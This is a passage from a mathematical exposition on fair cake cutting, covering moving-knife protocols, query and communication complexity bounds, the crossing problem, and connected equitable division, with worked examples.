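| 3 | 0.250 | 0.750 | −0.094 | 0 and 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.729 | 0.038 | 0.177 and 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.217 | 0.740 | −0.037 | 0.177 and 0.217 |

After R rounds, player 1 values [s,u] at no more than 1/2^R. Since the density is at least δ, the length of [s,u] is at most 1/(δ·2^R). Each device changes by at most ζ times that length between s and u, so the change is at most ε once R reaches log₂(ζ/(δε)). The trigger has opposite signs at s and u, and its values there differ by at most ε, so both are within ε of zero. The protocol can return either time, along with the device values it has already found there.

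By the intermediate value theorem, the trigger is exactly zero at some moment between s and u, so the reported positions are also within ε of positions where real moving knives could have stopped.

Each round uses one Cut query to find z and at most (K−1)ℓ queries to update the devices. Both counts are fixed, and the number of rounds R is log₂(1/ε) plus a constant, so the step uses O(log(1/ε)) queries.

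A protocol with at most r steps needs at most r such searches. Robustness guarantees that the final allocation is ε-fair, so the whole protocol also takes O(log(1/ε)) queries and makes no more cuts than before. Brânzei and Nisan state their main theorem on moving knives in this form, and it holds for any fairness notion that meets their condition for approximation.

The constants hidden in the bound are easy to work out for Austin's procedure. The right-hand knife moves at most Δ/δ times as fast as the left-hand one, so the trigger changes at a rate of at most Δ²/δ. Setting ζ = Δ²/δ gives

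R = log₂((Δ/δ)²/ε) rounds, rounded up.

If all densities lie between 1/2 and 2, reaching an error of one in a million takes at most 24 rounds, compared with 20 if the bound depended only on ε. If they lie between 1/1000 and 1000, it takes at most 60. Uneven tastes add rounds only in proportion to the logarithm of the unevenness.

### What the density bounds do

The proof needs the lower bound δ to conclude that an interval of little value to player 1 is also short. Bob's density, 2x, has no positive lower bound because it falls to zero at the left-hand end of the cake. The first three rounds divide his value for the interval by eight but reduce its length only from 0.707 to 0.250, while three halvings by length would have reduced it to 0.088. Carol's and Erin's densities also fall to zero at one end, so the theorem in this form doesn't apply to any of the three players.

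In the stronger RW⁺ model, the search can halve the time interval directly by using the midpoint of [s,u], however player 1 values that part of the cake. Brânzei and Nisan therefore drop the lower bound in their RW⁺ version of the theorem and keep only the upper bound.

However, the Lipschitz condition still requires something like a lower bound on the density. Suppose that Carol moves the knives in Austin's procedure. Her density, 2(1−x), falls to zero at the right-hand end, so the right-hand knife must speed up as it approaches that end to keep half the value between the two knives. At time t it is at 1 − √((1−t)² − 1/2), and its speed grows without limit as t approaches her halfway point, 0.293, so the movement is continuous but not Lipschitz. Bisection still works, but near the end of the movement the error in the knife's position shrinks only like the square root of the interval's length.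 Each extra digit of accuracy then takes about twice as many rounds as it would if the movement were Lipschitz.

A common repair mixes a little uniform value into each valuation. In *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting*, a player with density v who isn't already hungry acts as if the density were (1 − ε/2)v + ε/2. This changes the value of any piece by at most ε/2 and keeps the density at ε/2 or more. The speed limit ζ grows as ε shrinks, but only its logarithm affects the number of rounds. For Austin's procedure with Δ = 2, the formula above gives 4 + 3·log₂(1/ε) rounds, roughly three times as many as before. The players themselves have to use the altered valuations when they answer queries. A referee who could ask only about the original valuations would need an extra search to find each altered Cut answer.

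The upper bound Δ, by contrast, prevents value from being concentrated in a sliver of cake. Brânzei and Nisan show why this matters in a weaker model that allows only Eval queries. Without an upper bound, an adversary can place everyone's entire value inside an interval that all the queries so far have missed, so no finite number of queries guarantees even a roughly fair division. With an upper bound, O(log(1/ε)) Eval queries can replace any Cut query to within ε.

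Some protocols, such as the direct imitation of Austin's procedure, need neither bound. Brânzei and Nisan warn that this may not be possible when devices depend on one another in more complicated ways. For additive valuations, *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* describes a general way to obtain an upper bound. The protocol measures position along the cake by the merged order of the players' value marks instead of by distance. This stretches the places where value is concentrated, and for n players it produces nearby valuations with densities of at most n. Each query to the new valuations takes a logarithmic number of queries to the old ones. Very high densities may therefore raise the power of log(1/ε) in the query count, but they do not turn an efficient search into an exhaustive one.

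### Where the intermediate value theorem comes in

*Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting*, also by Brânzei and Nisan, extends the definition. Instead of placing a device through at most ℓ queries, a player may now use their whole valuation in any way, as long as the result is Lipschitz. Brânzei and Nisan remark informally that protocols in this larger class depend only on the intermediate value theorem and don't need a "full-fledged" fixed-point theorem. They don't prove this, but the definition makes clear what they mean.

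Two cuts can move independently, so the ways of cutting a cake twice form a two-dimensional set. A moving-knife step follows a single curve through this set, because one clock determines the positions of both cuts. The trigger is a number that varies along the curve, so the intermediate value theorem applies to it. Its sign at any intermediate point shows which part of the curve to keep. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a solution exists in a set of two or more dimensions, but it doesn't provide a curve that leads to the solution.

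Each device depends only on those numbered before it, so the protocol can calculate them one after another without a fixed-point theorem. If two knives could each depend on the positions of both, placing them at a given time would require solving the equations x₂ = F(x₂,x₃) and x₃ = G(x₂,x₃) together. If F and G are continuous and take values between 0 and 1, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a solution exists. However, it doesn't provide a way to find the solution with a few queries, and the solution need not move continuously as time passes.

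### How much the definition assumes

The simulation theorem follows from the definition with little further work. The Lipschitz condition bounds the error. The numbering of the devices and the limit of ℓ queries make it possible to find the knives' positions at any given time with few queries. The robustness condition directly assumes that small errors in the steps cause only small unfairness in the result. The rest of the proof is ordinary bisection. How informative the theorem is therefore depends on how broad the definition is. No proof can establish that a formal definition matches an informal idea, so we can only compare the definition with examples.

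The robustness requirement excludes little of value. The variant that gives one player the whole cake is contrived, and a protocol whose fairness disappears with the smallest error would be useless in practice. The rule that a single player places each device with a few queries is more restrictive, because a knife could also move continuously with its position depending on a negotiation among several players.

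Such a knife sometimes still fits the definition. In a proof for three players by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, a main cut m slides across the cake, and a second cut divides the part to its left. Each player marks the point that halves [0,m] by their own valuation, and the second cut goes at the middle mark. With additive valuations, finding each mark takes one Eval query and one Cut query. The middle mark never moves further than the mark that moves most, so its position is a Lipschitz function of the three. The protocol can therefore treat the marks as three knives and calculate the second cut from them. If the players can answer only Eval queries, finding each mark requires its own bisection, and the total rises to O(log²(1/ε)) queries.

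The same researchers' proof for five players does not fit as it stands. For each position of the main cut, it sets the lengths of four pieces so that, whichever player leaves, the other four can share those pieces without envy. These lengths depend on all five players' preferences at once, so no player could set one alone, even after seeing the other lengths. Finding all four takes O(log²(1/ε)) queries for each position of the main cut, a number that grows as ε shrinks, and the complete search takes O(log³(1/ε)). Yet the existence proof uses no fixed-point theorem beyond the intermediate value theorem, which it applies several times in nested searches.

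Brânzei and Nisan's remark is therefore more secure in one direction than in the other. A protocol in their class needs only the intermediate value theorem, but an argument that needs only that theorem may lie outside the class. The five-player proof doesn't rule out a five-player protocol within the class.

Nested searches also raise a difficulty that a single movement avoids. The inner search has to return a position that varies continuously with the outer clock, and the intermediate value theorem does not ensure this. Suppose a device's value s must satisfy s³ − s = t while t rises from −1 to 1. A solution exists for every t, but the one that starts at about −1.32 moves smoothly only until t reaches about 0.385, where that branch of solutions ends. After that, the only solution is above 1.15, so the device would have to jump. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues rule out such jumps for hungry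 players by proving that the four lengths are unique and change continuously with the main cut.

One could widen the definition to allow searches nested to a fixed depth d, provided that the inner solutions are as well behaved as ordinary devices. Bisection would then take on the order of (log(1/ε))^d queries, which is more than for a single movement but still grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/ε. Neither class can therefore contain a protocol for a problem where the number of queries has to grow like a power of 1/ε, such as finding connected envy-free pieces for seven or more players.

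Every moving-knife procedure that Brânzei and Nisan know of in the literature fits their definition with a constant number of steps. These include the procedures for giving all players equal value, for dividing a cake into three envy-free single pieces, and for envy-free division among four or five players who may each receive several pieces. They write that the family "seems to" capture everything that people have so far called a moving-knife procedure, and in the abstract of the published version they announce the simulation for "a large subclass" of such procedures. The paper with the five-player proof appeared in November 2026, nine years after the definition, and presents the result as an existence proof and a query algorithm, without calling it a moving-knife protocol.

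## The same protocols measured in bits and rounds of communication

Counting queries gives every answer the same weight, although an answer is a real number that may have infinitely many digits. A player's values for [0,x] at all rational points x determine the player's whole valuation, and the player could interleave the digits of these values into one real number. A referee who received that number exactly would learn the whole valuation from one answer.

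Robertson–Webb queries do not allow this trick, but exactness still affects what researchers can prove. Edmonds and Pruhs, who proved the n log n lower bound for deterministic proportional division, extended it to randomized protocols in a version where players cut with only finite precision. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues caution that their query bound for five players does not by itself imply the same bound on bits.

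### The communication model

*Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* measures protocols by the number of bits the players exchange. Each player knows only their own valuation, and the players send messages in rounds until the messages determine an allocation. A protocol's complexity is the total number of bits sent in the worst case. The number of rounds also matters, because players can respond only to messages from earlier rounds. A deterministic protocol must always succeed, while a randomized one may fail with a small probability. The number of players is fixed, so only the dependence on ε matters.

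Stating a number between 0 and 1 to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 20 bits for a millionth. But no fixed number of bits is enough if value can be concentrated in an arbitrarily short stretch of cake, as is also true of Eval queries alone. A protocol that sends 20 bits and makes one cut has only about a million possible cut positions, and both players may have all their value in an interval that contains none of them.

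The model therefore assumes that no density exceeds a constant D. Each player can then divide the cake into m equal cells, with m proportional to 1/ε, and round the value of each [0, k/m] up to a multiple of 1/m. The player treats the value within each cell as evenly spread. With enough cells, this changes the value of any interval by at most ε. An exact answer about the rounded valuation takes O(log(1/ε)) bits, because within each cell the value of the cake up to a point rises linearly between two multiples of 1/m. A protocol with r queries becomes one with r rounds of O(log(1/ε)) bits each. It runs exactly on the rounded valuations, so its allocation is exactly fair for them and approximately fair for the real ones, and the argument needs no robustness condition.

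The general method of reassembling tiny cells also works as a communication protocol. The players send their complete rounded valuations in a single round. For an error of ε, this takes O((1/ε)·log(1/ε)) bits, or tens of millions of bits when ε is one in a million.

The number of cuts also needs a limit, because otherwise the players can get an almost perfect division without communicating. They can cut the cake into about 1/ε² equal intervals and toss a coin for each to decide who gets it. Everyone sees the same coins, so nobody has to send a message. With 10,000 intervals, Alice's share has an average value of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so it falls within 0.01 of 1/2 about 95% of the time. Bob's standard deviation is slightly larger, at 0.0058. An error of a millionth would take about a trillion intervals. In this model, the number of cuts may therefore depend on n but not on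 ε.

### Sliding a knife by message

A moving-knife step with a fixed number of devices takes O(log(1/ε)) rounds of O(log(1/ε)) bits each. The players search over time with the same bisection that Brânzei and Nisan use with queries, but now they announce rounded positions. In Austin's procedure, when Alice moves the knives, both she and Erin know the time being tested. Alice sends the position of her right-hand knife in about 20 bits, and Erin answers whether the piece between the knives is worth too much or too little to her. About 20 such exchanges reduce the error to roughly a millionth and use a little over 400 bits in total.

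A rounding error in one device carries over to the later devices that depend on it and can grow by a constant factor at each step. Players therefore announce the earlier devices with a few extra bits of precision. If the announced value of a trigger is within ε/2 of zero, the search stops. Otherwise the announced value has the correct sign, because it is off by at most ε/2.

This search can stop far from any point where real knives would stop. For example, if a trigger falls to ε/4, rises again and passes through zero only much later, the players may stop at the dip. The definition's robustness condition still makes the resulting allocation approximately fair, and the known procedures tolerate the error.

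### Easy, medium and hard problems

*The Query and Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Nisan, August 2017) sorted fair-division problems into three classes according to the protocols then available.

| Class | Best protocols known in 2017 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A bounded number of queries, giving a constant number of rounds of O(log(1/ε)) bits | Connected proportional division for any fixed n; envy-free division for any fixed n with a bounded number of cuts |
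| Medium | Moving knives, giving a total that grows like a power of log(1/ε) | Perfect division for two players with two cuts; connected equitable division for two players; connected envy-free division for three |
| Hard | Little better than sending whole valuations | Perfect division for three or more players; connected envy-free division for four or more |

Proportional division takes only one round. Each player sends the n−1 points that divide the cake into n parts they value equally. Alice sends 0.333 and 0.667, Bob 0.577 and 0.816, and Carol 0.184 and 0.423. Carol's first mark is the leftmost, so she takes the cake up to 0.184. Of the two players left, Alice has the leftmost second mark, so she takes the cake from 0.184 to 0.667, and Bob takes the rest. Alice's and Bob's pieces each contain a whole third as marked by their owner. Alice's piece is worth 0.483 to her, and Bob's is worth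 0.556 to him.

Even this problem needs Ω(log(1/ε)) bits, however many rounds the players use. Suppose two players have the same valuation, and every stretch between neighbouring possible cuts is worth a multiple of 1/101. Every piece is then also worth a multiple of 1/101, so one player gets at most 50/101, which is about 0.005 less than half. Such valuations exist, with bounded density, whenever the protocol has too few possible cut positions. To avoid them, a protocol needs at least on the order of 1/√ε positions, and the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions.

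The boundary between easy and medium problems is therefore not obvious, because a problem that a moving knife solves might be solvable faster with a few well-chosen messages.

### The crossing problem

Brânzei and Nisan expressed what moving knives do for two players as a problem about integers. Alice has a sequence x₀, x₁, …, x_m and Bob has y₀, y₁, …, y_m, all integers between 0 and m. The sequences start with x₀ ≤ y₀ and end with x_m ≥ y_m. Alice and Bob must find an index i such that the order changes, in either direction, between i−1 and i. A tie counts as either order. Here is a case with m = 8.

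| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, xᵢ | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Bob, yᵢ | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The order changes at 2, 4 and 7, and any of these is a correct answer. The players can find one by binary search. At index 4 Alice's number is smaller, so a change must occur to the right. Her number is still smaller at 6 but larger at 7, so the search returns 7.

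This is Austin's procedure in integers. For each position i/m of the left-hand knife, each player writes down where the right-hand knife should go so that the piece between the knives is worth 1/2 to that player. With m = 8, Alice's numbers for the first five positions, in eighths, are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and Bob's, rounded, are 6, 6, 6, 6, 7. Both numbers are 6 at i = 2, which gives the perfect division found earlier, with cuts at 1/4 and 3/4. Because ties count as either order, i = 3 is also valid, and at this coarse scale it leaves Bob 1/8 away from an exact half.

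Any crossing problem can also be translated into perfect division for two players, so perfect division for two players is as hard as crossing in general. The knife positions in Austin's procedure always move to the right, while the numbers in a crossing sequence can rise or fall. If both players add the same steeply increasing sequence to their own, both sequences increase and the comparisons between them stay the same. The players can then build valuations of bounded density whose knife positions are these numbers.

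Equitable division for two players corresponds to a monotone version, in which Alice's numbers never decrease and Bob's never increase as i goes from 0 to m. Alice's number at i is her value for the cake to the left of i/m, in units of 1/m, and Bob's is his value for the cake to the right.

| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's value for the left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
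| Bob's value for the right | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The order changes at i = 5, so the cut lies between 4/8 and 5/8. The exact equitable cut solves x = 1 − x², so x ≈ 0.618. The players can turn any monotone crossing problem into a cake by encoding their sequences in the middle third and making that third worth only 1/m to each of them. A cut that is equitable to within less than 1/m² must then fall at a crossing.

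The shared index makes the halving possible. Hollender, Maystre and Risse (2026), in *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves*, study two curves that join opposite corners of a square, each with its own time parameter, so a solution is a pair of times, one for each curve. The number of queries needed to find a solution can grow as a power of the grid size, although finding one is easy if the curves are monotone.

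### How many bits

In the general crossing problem, halving takes about log₂ m comparisons. Alice sends her number each time and Bob replies with one bit, so the total is O(log² m) bits. A randomized protocol can compare two k-bit numbers with O(log k) bits and a small chance of error, which lowers the total to O(log m · log log m). The same bounds apply to perfect division for two players, with m proportional to 1/ε.

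The monotone version needs only O(log m) bits, because the players can avoid sending whole numbers. If the values run from 0 to k, each player sends one bit to report whether their number at the middle index is below k/2. The replies lead to one of four steps:

- If only Bob's number is below k/2, the order has already changed, and the search continues to the left.
- If only Alice's number is below k/2, the search continues to the right.
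- If both are below k/2, the players replace every number above k/2 with k/2.
- If both are at least k/2, they subtract k/2 from every number and replace negative results with zero.

When both numbers are below k/2, the replacement is safe because Alice's numbers are below k/2 everywhere to the left of the middle and Bob's are everywhere to the right. At least one of the two numbers is therefore below k/2 at every index, and capping the other does not change which is larger. The subtraction is safe by the mirror-image argument. Each two-bit exchange halves either the range of indices or the range of values. For m of about a million, 40 exchanges (80 bits) are enough, while halving with full comparisons takes about 420 bits.

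The 2017 talk gave a bound of log²(1/ε) for all three medium problems. The revised text of *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* uses the monotone protocol to reduce this to O(log(1/ε)) for equitable division between two players and for connected envy-free division among three. Up to a constant factor, these two problems need no more bits in total than proportional division. Equitable division differs from the easy class in the number of rounds it needs.

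### Why a constant number of rounds is too few

Suppose Alice holds k separate monotone sequences, and Bob holds a partner for only one of them, number z. Alice doesn't know z. If she sends the first message and it has far fewer than k bits, it contains on average less than one bit about sequence z. A general lemma from communication theory shows that if this message has t bits, dropping it raises the probability of error by at most √(t/k).

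The k problems also fit into one longer crossing problem. Suppose Alice's three sequences are 0, 1, 2; 0, 0, 2; and 0, 2, 2. She adds 2 to each term of the middle sequence and 4 to each term of the last, then joins the three, writing each shared endpoint once, to get 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 6. Bob's sequence, 2, 1, 0, is paired with her middle one. He writes the maximum, 6, up to and including the start of the middle stretch, and 0 from its end onwards. Between them he puts his own middle number plus 2, which gives 6, 6, 6, 3, 0, 0, 0. This sequence crosses Alice's only inside the middle stretch, at the point that solves the original problem.

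A protocol with r rounds for the long problem therefore solves one of the short problems, and dropping its first message leaves r−1 rounds. Bob now speaks first, and the argument repeats with the roles exchanged. If each repetition shortens the problem by a factor of m^(1/r), then after r repetitions the players would have to find a crossing without any messages, which they cannot do reliably. The argument fails only if the messages have at least on the order of m^(1/r)/r⁴ bits. For any constant r, this bound grows like a power of 1/ε rather than like log(1/ε).

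If each round carries at most a fixed power of log(1/ε) bits, the players need Ω(log(1/ε) / log log(1/ε)) rounds. This bound holds even for randomized protocols and nearly matches the O(log(1/ε)) rounds of bisection. It applies to equitable division with one cut and perfect division with two, since monotone crossing is a special case of the general problem. A protocol with a bounded number of queries could be run in a bounded number of short rounds, so no such protocol exists for even approximate versions of these divisions. A few marks made in advance therefore cannot replace the moving knife here, as they can in the Dubins–Spanier procedure.

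For queries alone, Brânzei and Nisan's slightly stronger bound of Ω(log(1/ε)) covers equitable division as well as perfect division. The communication bound holds even when players may send any information about their valuations, but only for the minimum number of cuts. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* conjectures that this bound extends to any constant number of cuts and that connected envy-free division for three players is not easy either. Nobody appears to have closed the gap between the lower bound of log m bits for general crossing and the log² m bits that the deterministic protocol uses.

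The hard class has changed more. In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023), Hollender and Rubinstein showed that O(log²(1/ε)) bits are enough for connected envy-free division among four players, provided that extra cake never lowers a piece's value. They also proved that without this condition the players need a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε, the first such lower bound for any version of cake cutting.

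Hollender and Rubinstein had to give the players different valuations in their proof. If all players have the same valuation and know it, one of them can work out a fair division alone and announce the cuts, even when a referee would need a huge number of queries. So they hid a path in a network where each player sees some false connections, and only the connections that all players see are real. The 2026 lower bound for seven or more players with additive valuations is on the number of queries, so it does not by itself show that the players must exchange many bits.

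## Equal values for every player

Austin's method can make a division equitable by giving every player exactly 1/n, but a share may then consist of many scattered intervals. If each player must receive a single interval, the common value depends on the valuations and on the players' order from left to right, so nobody can fix it in advance. *Connected Equitable Cake Division via Sperner's Lemma* (Bhaskar, Sricharan and Vaish, 2024) cites experiments in which equitability predicted people's sense of fairness better than envy-freeness did.

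### One knife for each player

Brânzei and Nisan give a moving-knife protocol for any number of hungry players. The players are numbered from left to right in a fixed order. Player 1 slides a knife from 0 to 1 and reports the value of the cake to its left. Player 2 keeps a second knife at the point where the piece between the two knives has that same value to player 2. Player 3 does the same with a third knife, and so on. A player who has too little cake left puts the knife at the right end. When the last player's knife reaches the end, everybody stops, and each player takes the piece just to the left of their own knife.

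At every moment before the stop, the knives divide the cake up to the last knife equitably among the players. The table shows how the knives move for the order Carol, Alice, Bob.

| Carol's knife | Common value | Alice's knife | Bob's knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.290 | 0.524 |
| 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.560 | 0.821 |
| 0.268 | 0.464 | 0.732 | 1 |

Carol's and Bob's densities are mirror images, so the final cuts lie at x and 1−x. Alice values her piece at 1−2x, and Carol values hers at 1−(1−x)². These values are equal when x² − 4x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 2−√3, or about 0.268. Each player then values their own piece at 2√3−3, or about 0.464.

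This division also happens to be envy-free, because Carol and Bob each value Alice's piece at 0.464 as well. For some valuations of three players, however, no division into single pieces is both equitable and envy-free.

### A longer cake

The protocol is a single moving-knife step with n knives and one trigger. The obvious trigger, the position of Bob's knife minus 1, doesn't work because it stays at zero once the knife reaches the end of the cake. The step can return any zero of its trigger, including the moment when Carol's knife is at 0.3, which gives her and Alice 0.51 each and Bob 0.344.

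Brânzei and Nisan avoid this by imagining a cake of length n. The players keep their real valuations on [0,1], and all of them have density 1 on the extension from 1 to n. The referee calculates where the knives would stand on this longer cake. Call these positions y₁, …, y_n, and let the trigger be

f(t) = y_n(t) − 1.

At time 0 all the knives are at 0, so f(0) = −1. At time 1 player 1's piece is the whole real cake, worth 1. Each later player's piece must also be worth 1, so each takes one unit of the extension, giving y_n = n and f(1) = n−1. The knives move continuously because the players are hungry. By the intermediate value theorem, f is zero at some time, when the n pieces exactly cover the real cake.

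With Carol's knife at 0.3, Bob's imaginary knife is at 1.166 and the trigger is 0.166, so the step can no longer return that moment. The function f has only one zero, because every knife moves steadily to the right as the common value rises. Hungry players therefore have exactly one equitable division in each order.

Placing each knife takes at most two queries, so the simulation theorem gives O(log(1/ε)) queries when the number of players is fixed and the densities have positive upper and lower bounds.

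### Players who give some cake no value

Suppose Alice is on the left and Dave, on the right, uniformly values the middle half of the cake, [1/4, 3/4], and nothing else. As Alice's knife approaches 1/2, Dave's approaches 3/4. Just after that, Dave's knife on the longer cake has to jump to a point beyond 1, because the last quarter is worth nothing to him. The trigger jumps from −1/4 to a positive number, although a cut at 1/2 gives each player 1/2.

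A procedure by Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, handles such players. A screen shows the common value, which rises from zero, and the players move their knives to match it. When a player's knife reaches a stretch that the player considers worthless, the screen freezes and the player moves the knife across it. Everyone further right shifts their knives to keep their values unchanged. If one of them also reaches a stretch they consider worthless, they cross it in the same way. The screen then starts again, and the procedure ends when the last knife reaches the end of the cake. In the example, the screen freezes at 1/2 while Dave's knife slides from 3/4 to 1.

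The number of freezes depends on the number of worthless stretches, so it has no fixed bound. Brânzei and Nisan, who found their protocol independently, place this one outside their model, making it an exception among the known procedures. The exception matters little for approximate division, because mixing a little uniform value into each valuation makes every player hungry.

### Choosing the order

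The common value can vary greatly from one order to another.

| Order from left to right | Common value |
|---|---|
| Carol, Alice, Bob | 0.464 |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | 0.364 |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | 0.364 |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | 0.225 |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | 0.225 |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | 0.172 |

Only the top three orders give a proportional division. Cechlárová, Doboš and Pillárová (2013), in *On the existence of equitable cake divisions*, proved that at least one order always does. Brânzei and Nisan therefore run their protocol for every order, which takes up to 3,628,800 runs for ten players, and keep a proportional result.

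A lemma in *On the computability of equitable divisions* (Cechlárová and Pillárová, 2011) makes most of this work unnecessary. If a division gives each player a single piece, the equitable value for the same order of players lies between the smallest and largest values that players get in that division. If the equitable value were below the smallest, every player would get less in the equitable division, so its first cut would be further left and its last cut further right. There would then be two neighbouring cuts where the left one had moved left and the right one had not. The player with the piece between them would have a new piece that contains their old one, so they could not have lost value, which is a contradiction. The upper limit follows in the same way.

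So the players can run the Dubins–Spanier protocol and reuse its order. In the running example, the protocol produced the order Carol, Alice, Bob, with values of 0.333, 0.333 and 0.733. The equitable value for this order must therefore lie between 0.333 and 0.733. The lemma also shows that any two equitable divisions in the same order have the same value, even if the players are not hungry and the cuts differ.

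Trying every order is still useful because it finds the highest common value. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that no other division into single pieces is better for everybody than the resulting one. If a player leaves and the others divide the cake again by the same rule, none of them loses. A neighbour could take the departing player's piece, so by the lemma the new common value is at least the old one. If Bob leaves, for instance, Carol and Alice get 0.618 each.

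Both results also hold when values are in money and the players' totals differ, but an equitable division can then be far from proportional. If the cake is worth $1 to Alice and $10 to Bob, Bob gets at most $1, a tenth of his total.

### Fixed-point proofs of the same result

The moving-knife argument shows that hungry players have an equitable division for every order of the players along the cake. Cechlárová and colleagues proved the same for players who need not be hungry. They used generalized inverses, which assign a point on the cake to each value even when a valuation has a flat stretch and therefore no ordinary inverse. Yonatan Aumann and Yair Dombb gave another proof. They chose, among all divisions that give each player a single piece, one that makes the worst-off player as well off as possible.

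The proof in *Existence of a simple and equitable fair division* (Chèze, 2017) takes only about a page because it uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a fixed-point theorem about continuous functions on a sphere. Chèze describes a division by n numbers e₁, …, e_n whose squares are the lengths of the pieces and add up to 1. He gives the value of each piece the sign of its number, then subtracts the signed value of the first piece from that of each later one to get n−1 differences. Reversing the signs of all n numbers reverses the sign of every difference, so the theorem guarantees a point on the sphere where all the differences are zero and the pieces have equal values. For Carol, Alice and Bob, one such point is (0.518, 0.681, 0.518), which gives lengths of 0.268, 0.464 and 0.268.

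Bhaskar and colleagues use Sperner's lemma instead. They label each division with the player who gets the most value, breaking ties by the length of the piece and then by the player's number. They never label a division with a player whose piece is empty. Sperner's lemma guarantees n divisions, arbitrarily close together, with n different labels. In the limit, all players get the same value.

This proof covers valuations that the moving knife cannot handle, in which a player's value may be negative or depend on what the others receive. With negative values, however, some orders of the players may have no equitable division. Suppose player 1 has density −1 on the left half and 3 on the right half, player 3 has the reverse, and player 2 has density 1 throughout. In the order 1, 2, 3, at least one of the outer players gets no more than half the cake. If that piece isn't empty, its value to that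 player is negative, while player 2's value is never negative. If it is empty, its value is zero, but the other two players cannot both have zero. So no equitable division exists in this order. In the order 3, 2, 1, cuts at 1/5 and 4/5 give everyone 3/5.

The moving-knife proof assumes that adding cake to a piece always raises its value to the player who receives it. The common value then determines the first cut, the value and the first cut determine the second, and so on. This reduces the search for n−1 cuts to a search for one number. Chèze's proof lets the cuts vary independently, so it doesn't show that a fast search exists. A fixed-point proof therefore doesn't establish that a problem is hard; that takes a lower bound on the number of queries.

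### Finding the common value digit by digit

Cechlárová and Pillárová had already turned this structure into a query algorithm in 2011. They find an order that has a proportional division, then determine the common value in binary by testing in each round whether everybody can have a slightly larger amount. From left to right, all players except the last mark pieces they value at exactly that amount, and the last player reports whether the rest is worth at least as much.

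| Amount tested | Carol's mark | Alice's mark | Bob's value for the rest | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.793 | 0.371 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.384 | 0.853 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 0.209 | 0.584 | 0.658 | Yes |
| 0.4375 | 0.250 | 0.688 | 0.527 | Yes |
| 0.46875 | 0.271 | 0.740 | 0.453 | No |

After five rounds, the common value must lie between 0.4375 and 0.46875. Cutting at the marks for 0.4375 would give Bob too much, so the players mark pieces worth 0.46875 from the right. Bob marks 0.729 and Alice marks 0.260. Carol values what is left at 0.453, so the three values are within about 0.016 of each other.

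Each further round halves the uncertainty and takes n queries. If the players use Even and Paz's method to find the order, the total is O(n(log n + log(1/ε))) queries. For three players and an error of one in a million, fewer than 70 queries are enough. The method does not require hungry players or bounds on the densities.

Cechlárová and Pillárová prove that no finite protocol can replace the approximation with an exact solution when three or more players each want a single piece and the result must be proportional. In their construction, the cake has three sections, and each player values a different section at t and the other two at s, with s below 1/6. The only suitable division cuts at the borders between sections. If a query hits a border, an adversary can change s and t slightly and move both borders without contradicting any earlier answer.

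### How an adversary proves the lower bound

Brânzei and Nisan use a similar adversary to prove their bound of Ω(log(1/ε)) queries for approximate equitability between two players who each get a single piece. The adversary builds the valuations as the queries arrive, answering each one so that some valuations still fit all the answers and make every cut found so far unfair.

The adversary keeps the gap between two points x and y free of marks. For some numbers a < b, the players' values are as follows.

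| | [0, x] | [x, y] | [y, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.5 + a | b − a | 0.5 − b |
| Player 2 | 0.5 − b | b − a | 0.5 + a |

At the start, x = 0.4, y = 0.6, a = 0.05 and b = 0.06. Player 1 values the three parts at 0.55, 0.01 and 0.44, and player 2 values them at 0.44, 0.01 and 0.55.

Any cut outside the gap leaves the players' values at least b − a apart. Suppose player 1 takes the left piece. A cut at x gives player 1 a value of 0.5 + a and player 2 a value of 0.5 + b, and moving the cut further left widens the difference. A cut at y swaps these values, and moving it further right also widens the difference. If player 2 takes the left piece, a cut at x gives player 2 a value of 0.5 − b and player 1 a value of 0.5 − a, a cut at y swaps them, and the same reasoning applies.

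Now suppose the protocol asks player 1 to mark the point where the cake to its left is worth α. Let m = (a + b)/2. The adversary replaces a and b with new numbers a′ and b′ according to α:

- If α is at most 0.5 + a or at least 0.5 + b, the mark falls outside the gap, and a and b stay the same.
- If α lies above 0.5 + a but not above 0.5 + m, then a′ = m + (b−a)/100 and b′ = m + (b−a)/50.
- If α lies between 0.5 + m and 0.5 + b, then a′ = m − (b−a)/50 and b′ = m − (b−a)/100.

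Whenever the numbers change, the adversary chooses new points x′ < y′ inside the old gap and gives both players the values in the table, with a′ and b′ in place of a and b. The mark falls to the left of x′ if α is in the lower half of the range and to the right of y′ if α is in the upper half. The new gap therefore contains no mark, and b′ − a′ is exactly (b − a)/100. The adversary treats queries to player 2 as the mirror image.

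For example, if the first query asks player 1 to mark 0.553, then a′ = 0.0551 and b′ = 0.0552. The adversary can put the new gap between 0.49 and 0.51 and answer 0.45. It can also reveal both players' values at 0.45, because the equitable cut still lies somewhere in the gap.

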